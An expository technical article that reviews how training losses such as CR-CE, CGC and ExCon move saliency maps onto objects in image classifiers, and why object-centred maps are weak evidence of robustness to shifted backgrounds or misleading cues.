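A loss can pull saliency maps onto the object, and networks trained this way sometimes perform much better on images with unfamiliar backgrounds. But several experiments moved the maps without improving accuracy, and one contrastive network whose map lay on the object had learned a misleading cue inside it. A map centred on the object is therefore weak evidence that the network is reliable, unless the network is also tested on images where the background, or the cue inside the object, has been changed.

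### Penalising evidence from the context

The best evidence that moving the map can help comes from Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy (CR-CE), the loss that Setpal and Liu built on ContrastiveCAMs, their maps of the difference between two classes. In training, each picture comes with a mask that marks which grid cells lie on the object. Take the difference map of the correct class against a class $d$. Let $O_d$ be its sum over the object's cells and $C_d$ its sum over the context's cells. Cross-entropy can then be written as

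$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}=\log\sum_d e^{-O_d-C_d}$$

so evidence from either region lowers the loss equally well. CR-CE replaces $-C_d$ with $+\bar{C}_d$, where $\bar{C}_d$ is the sum of the absolute values in the context's cells:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CR-CE}}=\log\sum_d e^{-O_d+\bar{C}_d}$$

Suppose the only classes are cat and dog, and the difference map for a cat picture is 2 on the cat and 1 on the grass. If the network stopped using the grass, the cross-entropy loss would rise from 0.05 to 0.13, while the CR-CE loss would fall from 0.31 to 0.13. The CR-CE loss would also be 0.31 if the grass counted against "cat" by the same amount, so training with it pushes the context's evidence towards zero, whether that evidence is for or against "cat".

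Setpal and Liu fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks that had already learned ImageNet. Some datasets supplied the masks, and segmentation models drew the others. The finished network doesn't need a mask. To measure how much of a map lies on the context, they used the context contribution ratio,

$$R=\frac{\sum_i |m_i|\,(1-s_i)}{\sum_i |m_i|}$$

where $m_i$ is the difference between the correct class's map and the average class's map in cell $i$, and $s_i$ is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. The table shows the change from cross-entropy to CR-CE.

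| Test | Context's share of the map | Accuracy with shifted context | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 46% → 13% | 41.7% → 73.3% | 98.7% → 94.4% |
| Spawrious, hardest setting | 45% → 15% | 81.5% → 87.5% | – |
| ImageNet-BG | 32% → 15% | 74.8% → 75.8% | 82.9% → 81.9% |
| Hard-ImageNet | 69% → 36% | – | 95.8% → 91.4% |

The fall in the ratio is unsurprising, since the loss penalises nearly the same quantity. Accuracy with shifted context is a more independent test, and CR-CE improved it on all three datasets that include such a test.

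With the object covered in grey, the cross-entropy networks still gave the right class for 82% of Hard-ImageNet images, and the CR-CE networks for 50%. A network that used no context would be right about 7% of the time, because there are fifteen classes. The grey mask left the object's outline visible, but covering the whole bounding box gave similar results, 79% and 46%. So CR-CE changed the networks' behaviour as well as their maps, though the CR-CE networks still relied heavily on context.

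### Why the gains differ so much

On Waterbirds, every training picture shows a water bird by the water or a land bird on land, so the background alone is enough to predict the class. The shifted test pictures swap the backgrounds, so the background now predicts the wrong one of the two classes. The cross-entropy networks' accuracy fell by 57 points, to below the 50% expected from guessing. On ImageNet-BG, it fell by only 8 points, probably because a new background rarely favours any one wrong class among 1,000. CR-CE therefore had much less lost accuracy to recover.

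That can't be the whole explanation, because CR-CE recovered 55% of the lost accuracy on Waterbirds but only 11% on ImageNet-BG. Some of the accuracy drop on ImageNet-BG may be unrelated to reliance on context. For example, the edited pictures may look unnatural.

Mask quality may matter too. Waterbirds comes with masks, but the ImageNet masks were made by a segmentation model. Setpal and Liu also tested CR-CE with distorted masks that overlapped the originals by only about half. Accuracy with shifted context barely changed on Waterbirds, at 72.6%, but fell to 74.9% on ImageNet-BG and to 82.2% on the hardest Spawrious setting. The drops on those last two tests remove most of the improvement over cross-entropy, though Setpal and Liu call the degradation minor.

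The gain on ImageNet-BG grew from about 1 point to 2.1 when the resolution of the feature map doubled to 14 by 14 cells. The 14 by 14 comparison is also fairer, because the 7 by 7 baseline for ImageNet was a ready-made network with no further training, while its CR-CE counterpart had up to 20 more epochs.

### When the map and the accuracy disagree

Setpal and Liu also tested other methods that use masks, and for these the map predicted accuracy poorly. One of them, EBL, penalises positive evidence in the context. On Waterbirds, it raised accuracy with shifted context from 41.7% to 51.3%, although the context's share of the map rose from 46% to 56%. On the hardest Spawrious setting, it cut that share from 45% to 21%, but accuracy stayed at about 81%. Another method, GALS, steers Grad-CAM maps towards regions chosen with the help of a vision-language model. It cut the context's share on Spawrious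 to 28%, but accuracy fell to 78.7%.

Setpal and Liu suspect that softmax shift invariance is the cause. The rival methods train older kinds of map, which can move onto the object without changing the prediction. In one of their examples, the older map of a GALS network lies on the object while the ContrastiveCAM lies on the context. But shift invariance can't explain the Spawrious results, because the shares there come from ContrastiveCAMs, which remove it. The rival methods might also have done better with tuning, since their penalties stayed at the default strength.

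Changing the training pictures can work better than changing the loss. When Setpal and Liu added a copy of each Waterbirds picture with the other class's background and trained with plain cross-entropy, accuracy with shifted context reached 90.6%, compared with 73.3% for CR-CE. But the same approach lowered accuracy to 72.8% on ImageNet-BG and to 43.0% on the hardest Spawrious setting.

The number of classes may be part of the reason. The original pictures stayed in the training set, and each copy got a background from a randomly chosen other class. With two classes, the background carries no information about the bird. With 1,000 classes that each have a typical background, half the pictures with a given class's background still show that class, and every other class accounts for only 0.05% of them, so the background remains a strong clue. This could explain why pasting didn't help, but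 not why it did so much damage on Spawrious.

### Saliency maps inside contrastive training

Two methods from 2021 use the network's own saliency maps instead of object masks. One is ExCon, Zhang and colleagues' version of SupCon. It removes the pixels that score below 0.5 on a picture's Grad-CAM map and uses the masked picture as a positive if the network still classifies it correctly. Otherwise, ExCon discards the masked picture, while a variant called ExConB uses it as a negative for every anchor. Computing the maps requires class scores throughout training, so both methods alternate between training the backbone and the classifier in every epoch.

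On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy was 65.1% for ExCon and 64.7% for ExConB, compared with 62.9% for SupCon with the same alternating schedule. In the masking test by Zhang and colleagues, confidence fell by 63% on average with SupCon and by 36% with ExCon. This test may favour networks trained on masked pictures. ExCon hardly helped against adversarial noise. Under the weaker noise they tried, accuracy was 10.7% for SupCon and 12.7% for ExCon.

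The ExCon experiments didn't test changed backgrounds or measure how much of the map fell on the object, so it is unknown whether ExCon makes a network rely on the object. It could even make the network rely more on the background. If a network uses the sea to recognise ships, its map covers the sea, the masked picture keeps the sea, and the predicted class is still "ship". The loss would then pull the representation of a picture that is mostly water towards those of other ships.

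The other method, CGC, comes from *Consistent Explanations by Contrastive Learning* and adds a contrastive loss on Grad-CAM maps to cross-entropy. If someone crops or flips a photograph of a dog, the map should change in the same way. Let $g(x_i)$ be the map of picture $x_i$, and $T_i$ a random combination of cropping, scaling and flipping. The added loss is

$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{\exp\big(\text{sim}(T_i(g(x_i)),\,g(T_i(x_i)))/\tau\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big(\text{sim}(T_i(g(x_i)),\,g(T_j(x_j)))/\tau\big)}$$

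The CGC loss alters a picture's saliency map, for example by cropping it, and pulls the result towards the map of the picture altered in the same way. It also pushes the result away from the maps of other pictures, called negatives. The loss doesn't use the object's location. The negatives are needed because maps that cover every picture evenly would also stay consistent under cropping. On ImageNet, 40% of the map fell inside the object's box without negatives, compared with 55% for plain cross-entropy and 72% for full CGC.

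| Measure | Cross-entropy | With CGC |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, share of Grad-CAM map in the box | 54.8% | 71.8% |
| ImageNet, share with a second map method | 74.8% | 75.5% |
| ImageNet, accuracy | 76.1% | 74.6% |
| UnRel, share of Grad-CAM map in the box | 51.7% | 74.2% |
| UnRel, accuracy | 40.7% | 38.3% |

UnRel is a set of photographs with unusual combinations, such as a person riding a giraffe. If CGC made the network rely less on context, accuracy should fall less on these pictures than on ordinary ones. Instead it fell by 2.4 points, compared with 1.5 on ImageNet. The paper doesn't report variation between training runs, so this difference may be chance, but there is no sign of a gain.

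The second map method also suggests that the network changed less than its Grad-CAM maps did. With that method, the figure rose by less than a point, from 74.8% to 75.5%, while the Grad-CAM share rose by 17 points. *Consistent Explanations by Contrastive Learning* nevertheless presents the smaller rise as evidence that the improvement carries over to other methods.

CGC did improve accuracy when the classes differed only in small details, from 83.7% to 85.7% for aircraft models and from 80.1% to 81.5% for bird species. With only five training pictures per class, accuracy rose from 51.7% to 55.2% for birds and from 34.3% to 36.9% for cars. The share of the map on the car fell from 64% to 62% in the five-picture car test, so the better accuracy there didn't depend on a more object-centred map.

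### A misleading cue inside the object

A saliency map can correctly show that the network uses the object without showing that it uses the wrong property of the object. Baltatzis, Le Folgoc and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with artificial lung nodules in *The Effect of the Loss on Generalization*. The "benign" shapes had smooth outlines, the "malignant" ones had spikes, and the brightness of each shape could vary independently. The researchers trained LeNet-5, a very small convolutional network, on 170 pictures.

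They trained one network with cross-entropy. For the other, they trained the backbone with a contrastive loss on pairs of pictures, then froze it and trained a classifier on top. If $d$ is the distance between two embeddings, the loss for the pair is

$$\ell=\begin{cases}d^2 & \text{same class}\\ \max(0,\,1-d)^2 & \text{different classes}\end{cases}$$

Like SupCon, this loss takes its positives and negatives from the class labels.

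In the main experiment, the malignant shapes had a brightness of 180 and the benign ones 160. Baltatzis and colleagues chose these values so that the average brightness of the whole picture was the same for both classes. They then tested the networks at new brightness levels:

| Brightness in the test (malignant, benign) | Cross-entropy | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|
| 190, 150 (malignant still brighter) | 0.96 | 1.00 |
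| 150, 190 (benign now brighter) | 0.94 | 0.27 |

The contrastive network had mostly learned brightness rather than shape. In the example maps, its saliency is highest inside the shape, while the cross-entropy network's saliency runs along the border, where the spikes are. The contrastive network would probably get a better localisation score, because a map along the border extends outside the shape.

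The contrastive network didn't rely on brightness alone, though. In the reversed test, it recognised 1% of the malignant shapes but 53% of the benign ones, whereas a network that used only brightness should have got nearly all of both wrong.

Cross-entropy also failed when brightness was an easier clue. In another experiment, all the training shapes had the same brightness, which left the malignant pictures slightly darker overall (110 against 114). Both networks seem to have used that difference. When the malignant shapes became brighter than the benign ones, accuracy fell to 0.62 for cross-entropy and 0.15 for the contrastive network. In a third experiment, reducing the benign brightness in training from 160 to 150 lowered cross-entropy's accuracy in the reversed test from 0.94 to 0.59.

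The experiment shows that a map can fall inside the object's outline even when the network has learned the wrong thing. It doesn't show that SupCon generally prefers brightness to shape, because the loss, the network and the data all differ from those in the SupCon comparison, and the evidence about the maps is a few examples judged by eye. SupCon networks also usually train with random colour changes, which may make brightness a less useful clue.

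### Does guiding the maps change the network's behaviour?

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested whether training on object masks changes what a network relies on or only its saliency maps. They pasted small pictures of clothing onto CIFAR-10 backgrounds and added a shortcut, a cue that predicts the class in training but not in the test. The shortcut was a coloured square in the corner, a type of background or a tint over the whole picture. It matched the garment's class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training pictures, but only by chance in the shifted test.

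They compared four uses of the mask. Two change the training pictures. "Sufficiency" adds a loss on pictures of the garment alone against a plain background, and "uncertainty" trains the network to give equal probabilities to all classes when something covers the garment. The other two act on the saliency map. "Invariance" penalises saliency outside the garment, and "alignment" rewards a close match between the map and the mask.

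Changing the pictures improved accuracy in the shifted test by up to 4.8 points on average, almost entirely through sufficiency. Constraining the maps improved accuracy by at most 1.6 points, but raised the share of the map on the garment by up to 14 points. Dembinsky and colleagues used accuracy in the shifted test to choose the strength of each method, so these gains are probably overstated.

They also tested the networks on the garment alone and on the shortcut alone. The difference between the two accuracies,

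$$\Phi=A_{\text{garment}}-A_{\text{shortcut}}$$

is positive when the network does better with the garment. Sufficiency shifted this balance towards the garment most reliably, mainly for the coloured square and for backgrounds that strongly predicted the class. It worked less well for the tint, which also covers the garment and so survives when the background is gone. The brightness cue in the artificial nodules would cause the same problem.

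Dembinsky and colleagues attribute the weak effect of constraining the maps to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less useful once people optimise it. As with CGC, the improvement carried over poorly to other kinds of map. It was clearest for gradient-based maps, like those used in training, and weaker for maps made by covering parts of the picture and recording the effect.

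Faithfulness tests didn't establish whether the network had become more reliable either. In one setting with the coloured square, combining all four methods improved accuracy, made the network rely more on the garment and moved the maps onto it, yet faithfulness scores fell. The scores probably fell because the maps shifted more than the network's behaviour did, so they no longer showed its remaining sensitivity to the square. Conversely, an unguided network's map can be very faithful because it highlights the square that the network uses.

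The two approaches constrain different things, so these results don't necessarily conflict with the large gain from CR-CE on Waterbirds. Dembinsky and colleagues trained on the gradient with respect to the pixels. A small gradient means that a slight change to a pixel has little effect, but replacing the whole background could still have a large one. CR-CE uses maps that add up to the differences between logits, so a context cell with a value of zero contributes nothing directly to the prediction. But each cell of the last feature map draws on a much larger area than the square it covers, so a cell on the bird can carry information about the water. This may be one reason why CR-CE networks still lost 21 points when the backgrounds changed.

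Training on the object alone doesn't reliably help either. Setpal and Liu tried a method that blanks out the context in every training picture. When the context shifted, the method raised accuracy on Waterbirds to 61.7%, but lowered it from 81.5% to 78.5% on the hardest Spawrious setting and from 74.8% to 72.9% on ImageNet-BG. Sufficiency may work better because the network also trains on complete pictures.

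In an earlier paper, *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) found that training with masks improved accuracy when the test pictures differed from the training pictures. But the improvement was not strongly related to how far the maps had moved towards the features that experts had marked. They suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not always lie in a particular part of the picture.

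The choice of map can still affect accuracy. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) guided training with SmoothGrad maps instead of Grad-CAM maps, and accuracy on three unfamiliar datasets rose by 2.4 to 5.5 points. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture. Adding heavy noise to the guiding maps themselves lowered accuracy.

Other studies change the map without testing reliability. Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, trained 224 networks on chest X-rays, most of them with a penalty on Grad-CAM saliency outside the boxes that radiologists had drawn. Stronger penalties put more of the map inside the boxes and left median accuracy about the same. However, the maps highlighted fewer of the boxes, so a more concentrated map may leave out some of the disease.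 The training and test images came from the same dataset, so the results can't show whether the networks would do better at another hospital.

### When context is good evidence

Using context can make a network more accurate. *Noise or Signal* (2020) found that a deliberately misleading background could fool a network on 87.5% of pictures, but it also accepts that backgrounds are useful in some settings. They help most when the object is small or unclear. Suppose a picture set is so blurred that the object indicates the right class only 70% of the time, while the background still does so 80% of the time. A network that follows the background will then be more accurate than one that follows the object, as long as the background is wrong in fewer than 30% of pictures.

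The same reasoning applies to CR-CE. If a method lowers ordinary accuracy by $a$ points and raises accuracy with shifted context by $b$ points, it is better overall when the share of shifted pictures exceeds

$$\frac{a}{a+b}$$

On Waterbirds, this threshold is 12%. On ImageNet, it is 54% with the 7 by 7 grid and 34% with the finer one, so CR-CE would reduce overall accuracy in many ordinary uses. Accuracy can drop more when objects are small. On Hard-ImageNet, where objects fill only 14% of the picture on average, CR-CE lowered ordinary accuracy by 4.4 points with the 7 by 7 grid and 7.3 points with the finer one.

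Whether a network should use a background depends on whether the background will still predict the class in deployment. Water will usually remain a useful cue for ships, but a coloured marker next to a skin lesion may appear at one clinic and not at another. A network that relies on the marker could fail at the second clinic even if its ordinary test accuracy is excellent.

### What to test besides the map

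The most direct test of reliability is accuracy on pictures from the place where the network will be used. If none are available, one can swap the backgrounds of existing pictures, as the Backgrounds Challenge does.

Testing the object and the context separately also helps. How the object is removed matters, because a coat-shaped hole still reveals the class. Dembinsky and colleagues avoided this in training by covering the garment with a circle. When they tested backgrounds alone, they replaced the garment with the average background. If accuracy stays high without the object, the network can classify from context, and the user then has to decide whether that context is trustworthy.

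Cues inside the object need a separate test that breaks the link between the cue and the class. The contrastive nodule network scored 1.00 at new brightness levels as long as the malignant shapes stayed brighter, and its weakness appeared only when they were darker. For photographs, one could change an object's colour, brightness or texture to match another class.

If training used a saliency map, researchers should check the result with a different kind of map, preferably one made by covering parts of the picture instead of using gradients. For networks with a softmax, mapping the difference between two classes' scores also avoids the arbitrary part of the weights.

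All of these tests need several training runs, because networks with nearly equal ordinary accuracy can differ widely in accuracy when the context changes. Across three cross-entropy runs on Waterbirds, Setpal and Liu found a standard deviation of 0.1 points in ordinary accuracy and 4.2 points in accuracy with shifted context.
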